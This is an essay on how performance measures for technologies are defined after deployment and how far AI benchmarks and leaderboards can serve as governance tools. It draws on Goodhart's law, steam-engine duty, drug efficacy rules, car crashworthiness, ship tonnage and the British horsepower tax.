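# Defining success after a technology is deployed, and the limits of leaderboards as governance tools

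## Metrics, benchmarks and leaderboards, and the decisions they inform

Many technologies came into wide use before people agreed on how to judge their performance or safety. Engineers, buyers and public officials settled on measures later, often after a sale, a tax or a run of accidents made the question urgent, and those measures then changed what engineers built. This pattern extends from eighteenth-century steam engines to the artificial intelligence (AI) systems of the 2020s, which developers compare largely by their scores on standard tests. Buyers, investors and governments read public rankings based on these tests, and some use them to make decisions. Whether a ranking can support a decision depends on both the test and the decision.

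### Basic terms

A parent buying a bicycle helmet for a child wants to know how well each helmet would protect the child's head in a crash. Protection is a *construct*, a quality that one wants to know about; safety, fuel economy and coding ability are other examples. Nobody can measure protection directly, because that would require putting children in crashes, and accident records take years to build up. A laboratory therefore straps the helmet onto a metal head with a sensor inside, drops it from a fixed height onto a steel block, and records the peak deceleration in multiples of gravity (g), where a lower figure means a softer blow.

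The rule that turns the helmet drop into a number is a *metric*. It is also a *proxy*, a metric that people use because they cannot measure the construct itself, or cannot measure it in time. People who rely on the test assume that a helmet that softens the blow to a metal head on a steel block will do the same for a living head on a kerb. Evidence that a metric measures its construct is called *construct validity*, and a metric can be precise and repeatable while having very little of it.

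A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The laboratory has one if it fixes a set of helmet drops, from several heights and at several angles, and a rule for combining the results. A *leaderboard* is a public ranking of competing systems, such as a magazine's list of twenty helmets in order of their benchmark scores. Some leaderboards rank by votes instead of test scores. Rankings of institutions such as hospitals or schools are usually called *league tables*.

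In AI, the word "benchmark" tends to cover several things at once. In the 2026 essay *Compass and certificate*, the Stanford computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo lists a distribution of tasks, a scoring rule, a public comparison and sometimes a threshold for a decision. The distinction matters because someone can object to one part and accept the others. A helmet maker unhappy with a magazine's ranking may accept the drop tests but have a valid complaint about how the magazine weighted them, or may accept the scores and object only that a shop has refused to stock anything below tenth place.

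### Goodhart's law

Suppose sales follow the magazine's table. A maker can raise its score by improving the padding all round or by thickening it only where the metal head lands. The second option is cheaper and raises the score just as much, but it gives no extra protection to a child who falls at another angle.

*Goodhart's law* holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people gain by raising it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart and comes from monetary policy. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that central banks began setting targets for the quantity of money in the early 1970s, as a step towards controlling inflation. Money can be counted in several ways, and each country tended to choose the count that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the swings in interest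 rates of 1973–74 would have loosened them anyway, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the counts that central banks had targeted.

At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, Goodhart proposed a law: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The Lucas critique, a related but more formal idea in economics, holds that changing the method of control changes the incentives of those being controlled, and therefore their behaviour. Goodhart considers his version somewhat broader because it also covers the controllers. An authority that has set a target wants to show success, so it may knowingly let the people it regulates manipulate the result.

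Goodhart's law is now applied well beyond central banking, partly through Goodhart's own work. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, apply it to prediction models such as those lenders use for credit scoring. They calculate the error that arises when a model learns from honest data and later applicants alter theirs, which takes them some money or effort.

The American social scientist Donald Campbell had made a similar point about social statistics. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which he had presented at a conference in Hungary in May 1974, he argued that the more weight an indicator carries in social decisions, the more "subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His example of police clearance rates, the share of crimes that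 a force solves, shows damage to both the indicator and the work it measures. Under pressure to raise the rate, some officers made the statistic unreliable by failing to record complaints, or by recording them only after they had solved the crime. Justice suffered too, because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to a longer list of unsolved burglaries, some of which, according to the research Campbell relied on, he had probably not committed.

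Campbell's clearest illustration is a school experiment in Texarkana, where private contractors were paid according to how much pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to questions that were going to be on the final test. They argued that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test, and they were perhaps right about the contract. In effect, they were claiming that the metric had replaced the construct it was meant to measure. Campbell still thought such tests may well be valuable indicators under normal teaching aimed at general competence. He also called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal"; his cases show that such distortion happens, but not how often.

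The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." in a 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities. She was discussing examinations, and her account, as reproduced in Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)*, goes back to a 1792 proposal that examiners mark all answers with numbers so that they could declare one candidate the best. In the sentence after the famous one, which is rarely quoted with it, she adds that the more people come to expect good examination results, the worse those results become at distinguishing between candidates.

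Strathern's wording is the most memorable of the three and the least careful. Goodhart said "tend to", and Campbell made it a matter of degree, but Strathern's sentence has no hedge. Taken literally, it goes too far, since a measure can lose only part of its value. Alison Wolf gave the underlying reason for the loss in a talk on educational assessment: "People, unlike beams, do not simply lie there when they are being measured." How much value a measure loses depends on how strong the pressure is and how easily people can change the number without changing what it is meant to measure.

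### Formative and summative evaluation

The maker's engineers also use the drop test, long before the magazine does. They drop a prototype, change the foam and drop it again. The philosopher Michael Scriven introduced terms for these two uses in 1967. *Formative* evaluation takes place while a thing is being developed and serves to improve it. *Summative* evaluation serves anyone who needs a verdict for some other purpose, such as deciding whether to adopt the thing. *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven’s Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation* (Clinton and Hattie, 2024) repeats an analogy of Robert Stake's that Scriven liked to cite, in which evaluation is formative when the cook tastes the soup and summative when the guests taste it.

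The terms "formative" and "summative" came out of a disagreement about evaluating school courses. The psychologist Lee Cronbach held that evaluation contributes most while a course "is still fluid", and had little regard for appraisals of a finished product. Scriven replied that somebody still has to choose between finished products, and that no parent would want a child to learn reading by a method half as effective as another at the same cost. He objected to the idea that summative evaluation was menial work, though he did not rank it above formative evaluation.

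Clinton and Hattie stress that the distinction between formative and summative lies in a test's purpose, because people can interpret any test in either way. Scriven made two further points that bear on benchmarks. He rejected the idea that formative evaluation may be sloppier, arguing that if the midcourse readings are inaccurate, the corrections will probably send the project in the wrong direction, and such mistakes are expensive. He also saw no reason to keep formative work in-house. Field trials with ordinary users, and even full studies by outside experts, count as formative if the developer will still revise the product in response.

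Koyejo uses Scriven's distinction between formative and summative evaluation to explain why arguments about AI benchmarks go unresolved. A policy researcher complains that benchmarks are broken, and that a score on MMLU (a large set of multiple-choice questions for language models) is almost no evidence that a model is fit for a real setting. A machine-learning researcher answers that benchmarks have driven a decade of progress and that the field could not see where it was going without them. According to Koyejo, both are right. The machine-learning researcher is defending the benchmark as a compass, which only has to point towards better systems, while the policy researcher is attacking it as a certificate, which has to justify trust in a particular system for a particular use. Sometimes the two are also talking about different scores.

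In support, Koyejo cites interviews, published by Hardy and colleagues in 2025, with people who had used benchmarks in their work or had decided against them. Everyone used scores to compare models. Academics found public benchmarks suitable for tracking research progress, but people in product and policy work often found the same benchmarks, and even ones their own organisations had built for a specific task, inadequate for substantive decisions. The interviews are good evidence that opinions of benchmarks vary with people's jobs, but weaker evidence on whether either group has judged its benchmarks correctly.

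Koyejo distinguishes who acts on a score from whether they read it as a direction or an absolute quantity, two questions that people usually mix up. Typically the developer reads a direction and the outsider reads a quantity, but there are exceptions. An outsider may treat a model's place in a ranking as a verdict, and a developer may set an internal pass mark that a model has to reach before release. Koyejo uses the term "migration" for the error of taking a number that was good enough for one use and applying it to another without gathering the further evidence the new use requires. This happens easily in AI because developers announce the scores that guided their own work, and buyers and officials read the announcements.

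Koyejo thinks that formative work "runs fine on a rough signal", even one that somebody has partly gamed, because a wrong reading wastes one of the developer's training cycles and harms nobody else. Scriven would have disagreed on this point, though the disagreement is arguably smaller than it looks. An engineer comparing two foams can do without exact figures but needs to know which foam is better, and a test that gets this wrong is useless at any stage.

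### Level and order

The *level* is the absolute value of a score, and the *order* is the ranking of systems by score. Levels can change while the order stays the same. In an invented example, three helmets, A, B and C, give readings of 140, 170 and 210 g on a flat steel block. When the laboratory switches to a kerb-shaped block, the readings become 190, 220 and 260 g. Every level is worse by 50 g, but the order is still A, B, C. A parent who chose A because of the first test would make the same choice after the second. An official who permits only helmets under 250 g would approve C after the first test but reject it after the second.

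Koyejo's main evidence that rankings can survive in practice is a 2019 replication of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. Accuracy fell by eleven to fourteen percentage points on new images, but the models kept almost the same ranking. Koyejo treats this as proof that rankings can survive, not as a general rule, and the caution seems right. In the invented example, every helmet lost the same amount. If the maker of C had padded only the landing spots, C might have come first on the flat block and last on the kerb. A ranking survives a change in the test when the change affects all competitors alike, but it is at risk when some of them have prepared for the test much more than others.

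Whether a person needs to know how the options rank or how good each one is depends on the decision. The ranking is enough for an engineer choosing between two prototypes, a parent who will buy one of three helmets regardless, or a research funder with money for one team out of five. But a parent deciding whether a child should ride on a busy road at all needs to know how well the helmet protects, and a funder who could choose to back nobody needs to know how good the teams are. Some decisions fall in between. If helmet A costs twice as much as helmet B, the buyer needs to know how large the gap is and whether a gap of that size makes a meaningful difference to head protection, which the ranking alone can't show. Because all the helmets on the market might be bad, a regulator deciding whether one may be sold needs a measure of how good it is, and that measure has to represent the protection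 the test is meant to assess.

### Rankings, pass marks and legal standards

A ranking becomes a governance tool when someone outside the developer acts on it, even without a law. If a large shop stocks only the top ten helmets in the magazine's table, or a school recommends only those, every maker has a reason to change its helmets, or at least its scores. A funder who gives grants to the leaders has a similar influence, as does a regulator who picks products from the bottom of the table for inspection. When the makers' engineers use the same table to see whose foam works best, it is a technical aid. The outsider's decision creates the pressure that worried Goodhart and Campbell, and the pressure grows with the money or permission at stake.

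A ranking, a pass mark and a legal standard influence people's decisions in different ways, but they are easy to confuse. A product's place in a ranking depends on which other products are included. In a ranking of helmets, one will come first even if none of them is any good, and a helmet can drop five places without changing at all. A ranking also gives makers no point at which they can stop trying to score higher, which is an advantage if the scores track protection and a drawback if they do not.

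A *pass mark* is a threshold on the level. Every maker can pass it, or none, and a maker gains nothing by exceeding it. Anyone may set a pass mark, including the maker or the shop. It therefore needs a justification that a ranking does not, which is a reason to think 250 g is the right threshold.

A *legal standard* is a requirement backed by public authority, so a product that fails it may not be sold or must be withdrawn from sale. It does not have to include a pass mark; the law can also require a particular design, an inspection process or reasonable care. A magazine that rates products can leave its testing rules vague and correct itself in the next issue, but when a legal standard rests on a score, somebody has to settle who runs the test, on which samples, and how a maker can challenge the result.

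The 2026 essay *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, observes that regulators want definitive thresholds and the public wants clear judgments. It adds that a single score hides the trade-offs between qualities such as safety, robustness and fairness, which do not necessarily improve together. A helmet, for example, can absorb blows well but be so hot that children don't wear it. The essay recommends that overseers keep several measures, one for each quality. This makes trade-offs visible, although an official who must approve or reject a product still has to decide how much of one quality makes up for a lack of another.

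Koyejo calls governance the hardest case because of who is harmed by mistakes and when they come to light. A firm that distrusts a score can run a pilot with its own staff before deciding, but a regulator can seldom experiment like this. It can act after the event through monitoring, recalls and liability, demand public and standardised evidence in advance, or insist that deployment stay limited and reversible. If it relies on advance evidence, companies will optimise against whatever threshold the rule sets, and when that threshold is in the wrong place, the harm falls on people who had no part in the measurement. Certificates that meet the demand for advance evidence exist in narrow fields such as medical devices and aviation, but Koyejo argues that nobody yet has a general one for AI systems put to open-ended use.

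## How success was defined after deployment for steam engines, medicines and cars

Steam engines, medicines and cars were all in common use before anyone settled how to tell a good one from a bad one. The price of coal pushed an engine supplier and its customers to work out a measure together. Injuries and deaths led people to settle the question for medicines and cars, which in the United States required an act of Congress.

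### Steam engines and Watt's duty

Thomas Newcomen built a working steam pump for mines in 1712. Steam filled a cylinder, cold water condensed it, and air pressure drove the piston into the vacuum. Heating and cooling the same cylinder at every stroke burned a great deal of coal. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) explains that this hardly mattered at a colliery, where coal was cheap. The copper and tin mines of Cornwall had to bring coal by sea from Wales, and early in the century they also paid a heavy tax on it. *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (Pole, 1844) attributes the engine's slow start in the county to this tax.

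Few people recorded how much work an engine did for the coal it burned. The engineer John Smeaton collected figures for fifteen engines around Newcastle in 1769, 57 years after Newcomen's first engine. Pole reports that the best did more than twice as much work as the worst on the same quantity of coal. Without such a survey, the owner of the worst engine could not easily have learned how it compared with others.

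James Watt's patent of the same year described an engine that condensed steam in a separate vessel, so that the cylinder could stay hot. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton supplied drawings, supervision and a few parts at cost. They made their profit from a yearly premium equal to one-third of what a mine saved on fuel compared with a Newcomen engine. To calculate the premium they needed a measure of fuel economy, so Watt introduced the *duty*, the number of pounds of water an engine raised by one foot for each bushel of coal it burned.

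A pump that lifts 60,000 pounds of water 8 feet at each stroke does 480,000 foot-pounds of work per stroke. If the engine makes 200,000 strokes in a month and burns 2,400 bushels of coal, its duty is 480,000 × 200,000 ÷ 2,400, or 40 million foot-pounds per bushel. Watt invented a mechanical counter for the strokes. Engineers could calculate duty before anyone had a correct theory of heat.

The saving still depended on which engine the new one was compared with. In 1778 a committee tested two old engines at Poldice mine, and both sides accepted the result, a duty of about 7 million, as the standard. Pole records a later complaint that this standard left out Smeaton's improvements to the old type, which had raised its duty by 40 or 50 per cent. Watt had told Smeaton in a letter that "our own interest makes us except your improved engines". The omission raised the premium. A Watt engine with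 a duty of 20 million burns 7 bushels of coal on work for which a 7-million engine burns 20, so the premium, a third of the saving, is just over 4 bushels. If the standard were a 10-million engine, which would burn 14 bushels, the premium would be just over 2. Pole defends the standard on the ground that the miners had agreed to it. He writes that the partners reportedly took nearly £180,000 out of Cornwall for coal savings alone.

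Watt's figures for his engines proved more accurate than his baseline. Smeaton doubted them, but when he tested two of Watt's engines in about 1778, he found duties of around 18 million, double what Smeaton's own improved engines could do.

When the patent expired in 1800, Boulton and Watt left Cornwall and the mine owners stopped paying premiums. Those premiums had been the main reason for monitoring the engines' duty. The owners were content with the savings and let their engines deteriorate for about ten years.

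### Lean's Engine Reporter

In 1811 a group of mine managers in Cornwall, known as captains, started a monthly report on the county's engines. They appointed Joel Lean, one of the captains, to compile it. After his death his family continued the report, known as *Lean's Engine Reporter*, until 1904. It listed each engine's coal consumption, number and length of strokes, load, duty and cylinder size, and described the machine. According to Nuvolari, the captains wanted to spread the best methods quickly and make the engineers compete.

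The stroke counter sat in a locked box, so the men who ran an engine could not add strokes. The reporter was also independent of the engineer whose work he measured. Joel's son Thomas told a parliamentary inquiry that nearly all the Cornish miners employed him to inspect their engines, according to Partington's *An historical and descriptive account of the steam engine*. The Leans were not complete outsiders, though, since they belonged to the small world of Cornish engineering and had opinions about it. A biography of the engineer Richard Trevithick, reproduced in Grace's Guide, says Lean favoured Watt over Trevithick, but its author was Trevithick's son and hardly neutral himself.

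The average duty of the reported engines rose from about 19 million in 1812 to nearly 49 million in 1838. The best engine of 1813 averaged 26 million over the year, and the best of 1835 more than 90 million. Nuvolari, in *Data for engineering design*, dates the end of this rapid growth to about 1846. Some of the growth came from improvements to existing engines. A Boulton and Watt engine at Stray Park gave 16 million when the reports began and 32 million three years later, so it had been burning about twice the coal it needed. Later gains came from high-pressure steam, which Trevithick first used in a Cornish pumping engine in 1812. The engine admitted steam for only part of the stroke and let it expand for the rest. Many small changes to boilers, valves, pumps and insulation followed, and Pole found it difficult to say who had made which.

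Engineers outside Cornwall had trouble believing the duties reported there. A correspondent in The Spectator's *Steam-Engines in Cornwall* (1829) listed the duties of leading engines and asked why engines elsewhere did not equal them. One possible answer was that the figures were wrong. In 1838 G. H. Palmer calculated that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million, a limit the average reported engine in Cornwall had already passed. He relied on the accepted theory that heat was a fluid called caloric, which made his doubt reasonable, but the theory was wrong. Palmer did not question the Cornishmen's sincerity, but in 1839 Robert Armstrong, who defended Lancashire practice, called their figures "gross exaggerations". Even Trevithick wrote, in a letter of December 1828 printed in the *Life of Richard Trevithick*, that something in the duty of the best engines had not yet been accounted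 for.

Other critics questioned the measurements. The reporter calculated the water pumped from the size of the pumps and the number of strokes rather than weighing it, so a leaking valve or a short stroke would make an engine's duty look higher than it was. The coal records might also be wrong. Pole answers these objections and argues that the best reply is the steady improvement in duty. This argument is weak, because reported duty can also rise as people get better at producing high figures. The special trials are stronger evidence. Pole lists one in 1815 to check the reports and others in 1827, 1828 and 1834, and a Cornish engine at Old Ford in London let outsiders see the performance for themselves. But under test conditions a large engine could reach a duty of about 125 million, well above anything it achieved over months of ordinary pumping.

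The weight of a bushel of coal also varied somewhat between sources. Nuvolari takes it as 84 pounds, while Pole says the reports of the 1840s assumed 94. A duty of 84 million per 94-pound bushel is about 75 million per 84-pound bushel. This difference is far too small to explain the rise in duty, but it is large enough to reverse the ranking of two engines if their duties were calculated with different bushel weights.

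Duty also omitted the cost of repairs. Cornish engines ran day and night, and high-pressure steam put heavy strain on the valves, the beam and the pump rods in the shaft. Pole's treatise discusses how breakages from the shock at the start of each stroke limited how far engineers could take expansion. Repairs could therefore use up some of the money an owner saved on coal. It is hard to establish whether engineers strained their engines to look good in the *Reporter* or only because coal was expensive, since either motive would have led them to do the same thing.

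Nuvolari attributes the reports' success to how Cornish mining was organised. Investors usually held shares in several mines at once, so they gained when engines improved across the district and had little reason to keep a good design secret. Engineers took single commissions and competed for a high published duty, which helped them get the next one. They could also learn from the reports, which printed each duty beside a description of the engine. Resentment of Boulton and Watt, who had used their patent to block other people's designs, had also put people in Cornwall off patents. By Nuvolari's count, Cornwall's share of British steam-engine patents fell from over 9 per cent before 1813 to under 1 per cent in the four decades after, when its pumping engines were the most efficient in the country.

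This account is persuasive about motives but cannot isolate the effect of publication. Trevithick's engine appeared within about a year of the first report, and copper mining was expanding, so the mines would have bought new and better engines even without the reports. In Manchester, by comparison, steam users formed an association in 1855 with Lean's reports as a model, but it identified each firm by a number unless the firm agreed to be named. Only a small portion of steam users joined. This fits Nuvolari's explanation if, as seems likely, mill owners seldom invested in their rivals' mills.

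### Medicines and the 1962 efficacy requirement

Buyers of coal could see the bill, but a patient who recovers after taking a pill cannot easily tell whether the pill helped. For a long time, American law did not require manufacturers to show that a drug worked. From 1938, after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent had killed more than a hundred people, they had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe. Doctors still judged whether it worked from experience and from what the manufacturers told them.

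Senator Estes Kefauver began holding hearings on drug prices and advertising in 1959, but a strong law seemed unlikely until the public learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, most of them in Europe. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments in October 1962. The most important change concerned efficacy, even though the disaster had been one of safety and an FDA reviewer had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old rules. Manufacturers now needed "substantial evidence" that a drug did what its label claimed, which the law defined as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts.

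The requirement also applied to drugs the FDA had already allowed on sale since 1938. In 1966 the agency asked the National Academy of Sciences to review them. Thirty panels of specialists rated some 16,000 claims on a scale from effective, through probably and possibly effective, to ineffective. The FDA turned the ratings into decisions under its Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI) programme. By 1984 the programme had covered 3,443 products, of which the FDA had found 2,225 effective and 1,051 not effective, with 167 still pending.

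About three in ten products had therefore failed a test that did not exist when they went on sale. This is a share of products, not prescriptions, so it does not measure how many patients took something useless. A verdict of "not effective" could also mean that the manufacturer lacked adequate evidence, not that the drug was proven to do nothing. For some products, such as Upjohn's Panalba, a widely sold combination of two antibiotics, the ingredients worked separately and the objection was to selling them together. Upjohn fought the FDA's decision in court and lost in 1970.

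That dispute and others like it forced the FDA to define more exactly what the law meant by "well-controlled investigations". It issued detailed criteria in 1970, eight years after Congress wrote the phrase, and the Supreme Court upheld its approach in 1973. The review of old products thus helped make controlled trials the normal route to approval for new drugs.

### Cars and crashworthiness

For much of the twentieth century, Americans concerned with road safety mostly asked why drivers crashed. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) summarise the resulting remedies as driver education, licences and laws against drunk driving. These were sensible, but they didn't address what happened to people inside a car once it crashed.

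Hugh DeHaven, who had survived an aeroplane crash as a trainee pilot in the First World War, first asked that question about aircraft and falls. In a 1942 paper he examined people who had survived falls from great heights, and concluded that a body can survive a very sudden stop if something spreads the force and gives way a little. His group at Cornell University later collected police and medical reports on car crashes. They found that the same parts of the car, including the steering column, repeatedly injured people, and that doors burst open and let people be thrown out. Even when a driver's mistake caused the collision, the manufacturer's design determined what the driver's chest hit. The degree to which a vehicle protects people in a crash came to be called *crashworthiness*.

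Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) brought the argument to a wide audience, and Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966. The act defined safety to include protection against injury when accidents occur. It set up a federal body, the forerunner of today's National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and required it to write standards in objective terms. The first standards applied to cars built from January 1968 and included requirements for seat belts, door latches and steering columns that collapse under load.

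Judges took longer to agree that manufacturers had to design cars for crashes. In 1966 a federal appeals court held that they had no such duty because collisions were not part of a car's intended purpose. Another appeals court disagreed in 1968, in a case about a steering column that a head-on crash had driven into the driver's head. It reasoned that manufacturers know that cars crash. Safety standards also had to be stated in objective terms, and in 1972 a court sent back a rule on automatic restraints because the government had not specified the test dummy closely enough for different laboratories to get comparable results.

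Nader claimed in 1985 that the federal programmes had saved more than 150,000 lives. A later NHTSA report, which Weidinger and colleagues also cite, estimated that 613,501 lives were saved between 1960 and 2012. Both figures come from interested parties, a campaigner for the law and the agency that enforces it. Deaths per mile driven had been falling for decades before 1966, as roads, cars and medical care improved, so simply comparing deaths before and after the act would overstate its effect. NHTSA's method avoids this by estimating the effect of each safety feature separately. More than half of its total comes from seat belts, so the benefit still depended on people wearing them.

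### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described the difficulty that these cases illustrate, now known as the *Collingridge dilemma*. People can change a technology cheaply while it is new, but they cannot yet foresee which of its effects will matter, and by the time the effects are plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. A British royal commission in the first decade of the twentieth century thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads, so a safety standard written then might well have focused on dust.

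Technologies vary a good deal in how hard they are to change after deployment. A Cornish engineer could insulate a cylinder or fit a new boiler and see the result in the next month's figures. A drug that does not work can only be withdrawn, and manufacturers with sales to protect will resist. Cars fall in between, because new models can change within a few years while old ones stay on the road for another decade or more.

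The other half of the dilemma, that people cannot know early on what to ask for, has at least one apparent counterexample. In December 1907 the US Army Signal Corps advertised for a flying machine, before any army had one in service. The machine had to carry two people and enough fuel for 125 miles, stay up for an hour, land undamaged, and reach 40 miles an hour in still air. The price rose by 10 per cent for each mile an hour above 40, up to 44, and fell by 10 per cent for each one below, down to 36. The Army would refuse anything slower. Some commentators thought no machine in the world could meet the terms. The Wright brothers bid $25,000, averaged more than 42 miles an hour in the speed trial of 1909, and collected a $5,000 bonus.

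Defining success before adoption worked in this case, but the conditions were unusually good. The Wrights had first flown in 1903 and had told the War Department what they could offer, so the Army had reason to think its specification could be met. The Army was also a single buyer with a military use in mind and no existing fleet to replace.

The specification was much less successful on safety, although it did require a way to descend safely if the engine failed. During the first trials, in September 1908, a propeller broke and the machine crashed, killing Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge and badly injuring Orville Wright. The Army later bought aeroplanes with the engine mounted behind the crew, where it could crush them in a crash. It stopped flying machines of this type only in 1914, after a series of deaths. A buyer can specify speed and load in advance much more easily than protection against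 a kind of accident that nobody has yet studied.

Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that people can correct cheaply, and watching them closely enough to notice when they need correcting. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem.

### Refining the measure, and the cost of delay

Weidinger and colleagues draw three lessons for AI from the history of safety testing. Measures should track performance in real use, institutions must exist to apply them, and people must keep refining both what they measure and the instruments they use. Crashworthiness at first meant protecting the people in the car, and European rules later extended it to pedestrians and cyclists. When thermometers disagreed with one another, their makers found better liquids, and scientists learned more about temperature itself through further work on calibration.

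For AI, the paper proposes comparing results before release with what happens afterwards. A benchmark might show that a model writes code that runs, while monitoring shows that users often misunderstand the code and apply it wrongly. The developer could then add a test of how readable the code is. By December 2023, however, fewer than 6 per cent of evaluations of generative AI took any account of how people interact with the system. Cornish pumps had one job, but developers leave the purpose of generative AI systems open, which makes them harder to measure than most products, according to the paper.

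The steam engine is also a partial exception to the lesson about refinement. Watt's duty kept the same basic definition for over a century, while the counter, the inspection and the publication improved. The definition could stay the same because it was already close to what the owners cared about, the coal bill. Safety and efficacy are less definite, so their first definitions were bound to need more work. Each change to a measure also makes it harder to compare new results with old ones, as happened with the two bushels, so whoever changes it needs to run both versions side by side for a while.

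The harm done by the delay depended largely on who bore it. Cornish mine owners wasted their own coal, and once they had figures they could stop within a few years. Patients paid for drugs that did not help them, and some presumably went without treatment that would have. No one added up that loss, and the last of the DESI cases were still open decades after the law had passed. There is some indication of the scale for cars. NHTSA estimates that vehicle safety features saved about a hundred lives in the United States in 1960 and more than 27,000 in 2012. Some of those lives could not have been saved earlier because the technology did not exist. But seat belts did, and carmakers were still selling most of them as optional extras at the start of the 1960s.

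## How measurement formulas shaped ships, car engines and racing yachts

Calculating an engine's duty required a counter and a record of the coal used. Tax officials and race committees usually want a number they can work out from a few tape-measure readings. A formula that simple has to leave things out, and designers soon learn what it omits. British merchant ships, British car engines and ocean-racing yachts all took odd shapes as a result, and critics blamed the ship and yacht formulas for deaths at sea.

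### The tonnage rule in force until 1836

Tonnage was originally a count of wine casks. Hermance (1920), in *Rules for Calculating Tonnage*, traces the word to the tun, a large cask, because the earliest way of measuring a ship was to count the tuns it could carry. British officials later calculated tonnage from the hull and used it to set the dues that a ship paid. Until January 1836 their formula, with L for length and B for breadth, both in feet, was:

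tonnage = (L − 3B/5) × B × (B/2) ÷ 94

The subtraction allows for the slope of the bow. The formula uses half the breadth in place of a measured depth, as if every ship were half as deep as it was broad.

A ship 100 feet long and 25 feet broad measures 85 × 25 × 12.5 ÷ 94, or about 283 tons. One of the same length but 20 feet broad measures about 187 tons. Suppose the first is 12.5 feet deep, as the formula assumes, and the builder makes the second 16 feet deep. Treated as boxes, they enclose 31,250 and 32,000 cubic feet, so the owner of the narrow ship has slightly more room but pays dues on a third less tonnage.

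Besides paying dues based on tonnage, owners bought and sold ships by the ton, according to the Encyclopaedia Britannica's 1860 article *Tonnage*. To enter a ship in Lloyd's classification list, an owner had to provide timbers, anchors and cables in proportion to its tonnage, so a deep ship with a low measured tonnage could presumably also sail with lighter anchors.

According to the article, owners responded by having ships built very deep and narrow, until the average British merchantman could carry a third more weight than its registered tonnage. These ships were "little more than oblong boxes", too unstable to carry enough sail to get away from a coast when the wind was blowing them onto it. Every gale left wrecks along the shore, and Lloyd's recorded an average loss of six ships every four days, or about 550 a year.

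The article is convincing about the incentive but less convincing about the wrecks. Its figure covers losses of every kind and is hard to interpret without the number of ships at sea. A comparison with France would have been a better test, since the 1842 version of *Tonnage* records that French officials multiplied length, breadth and actual depth. Each trade's needs and risks also influenced how people built ships, so the tonnage rule was probably one cause among several.

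Accounts of shipbuilding after 1836 conflict, so they do not settle the matter. The 1842 article reported that the yards were already building better ships. But Marine Review (1920), the journal that printed Hermance's account, says builders went on making deep, dangerous vessels long after the law had changed. They still described their ships by the old tonnage, which made a deep ship seem to offer a lot of carrying capacity per ton. If so, the old formula kept influencing design after it was no longer used for taxation, because the market had adopted it. Owners may also have had other reasons to like deep ships.

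Including depth in a simple formula created a different problem. Marine Review reports that an earlier law, from 1694, counted depth, and that builders then made hulls very full so that they filled more of the box described by their three dimensions. The 1836 rule used breadths and depths measured inside the hull at a few fixed points. Builders could make the hull bulge between those points, or add deck cabins in forms the law's wording did not cover. For heavy cargoes, they could use thick timbers of light wood, which reduced the space inside without much reducing the weight the ship could carry. According to the 1860 article, these evasions were much less harmful than the old ones.

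### The horsepower tax on cars

Britain began taxing cars by horsepower in 1910. It did not test each engine but used a formula from the Royal Automobile Club (RAC), a motorists' organisation, which Grace's Guide's *RAC Horsepower* gives as:

horsepower = D² × n ÷ 2.5

D is the *bore*, the diameter of a cylinder in inches, and n is the number of cylinders. The formula omits the *stroke*, the distance the piston travels along the cylinder. The Ford Model T had four cylinders with a bore of 3¾ inches, so its rating was 3.75² × 4 ÷ 2.5, or 22.5 horsepower. Simanaitis (2013) puts its real output at 20 to 22 horsepower.

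Design Chambers argues that the formula had a sound engineering basis for leaving out the stroke. An engine's power depends on the pressure on its pistons, their area and how fast they move. If all pistons move at about the same speed, an engine with a longer stroke completes fewer strokes a minute, so the length of the stroke doesn't affect its power. A piston speed of 1,000 feet a minute and an average effective pressure of about 67 pounds per square inch give almost exactly the 2.5 in the formula. As engines improved, these assumptions stopped holding. Makers began to give both the rating and the actual output, so a car sold as a 16/65 had an RAC rating of 16 horsepower and an output of 65.

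The government kept the rating for tax anyway. Motor Sport's *A taxation anomaly which survived the budget* lists the rates per horsepower as £1 from 1921, 15 shillings (£0.75) from 1935, and 25 shillings (£1.25) from 1940. Designers could keep the tax down by making the cylinders narrow and making up the lost capacity with a longer stroke. Moss Motoring's *Stroke Me* gives the MG TC sports car, with a bore of 66.5 mm and a stroke of 90 mm, as a typical case. Its four cylinders hold 1,250 cubic centimetres, and its rating works out at 11 horsepower. An engine of the same capacity with equal bore and stroke would rate 13.4 horsepower, which at the 1940 rate would add about £3 a year to the owner's tax.

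A long stroke limits an engine's power, because the piston travels further in each revolution and reaches its top safe speed while the engine is still turning fairly slowly. *Motor Sport* blames the tax for holding back British engines in this way.

The tax's effect is easier to estimate than the effect on ships, because British engines can be compared with Continental ones. The engineer P. A. C. Brockington reported in *What is the Ideal Stroke-Bore Ratio* (1951) that the stroke of British engines before the war had averaged about 1.44 times the bore, against about 1.27 on the Continent. The gap is only a rough guide to what the tax did, because roads and buyers differed as well as taxes. Continental engines had long strokes too, which shows that much of the long-stroke fashion had other causes.

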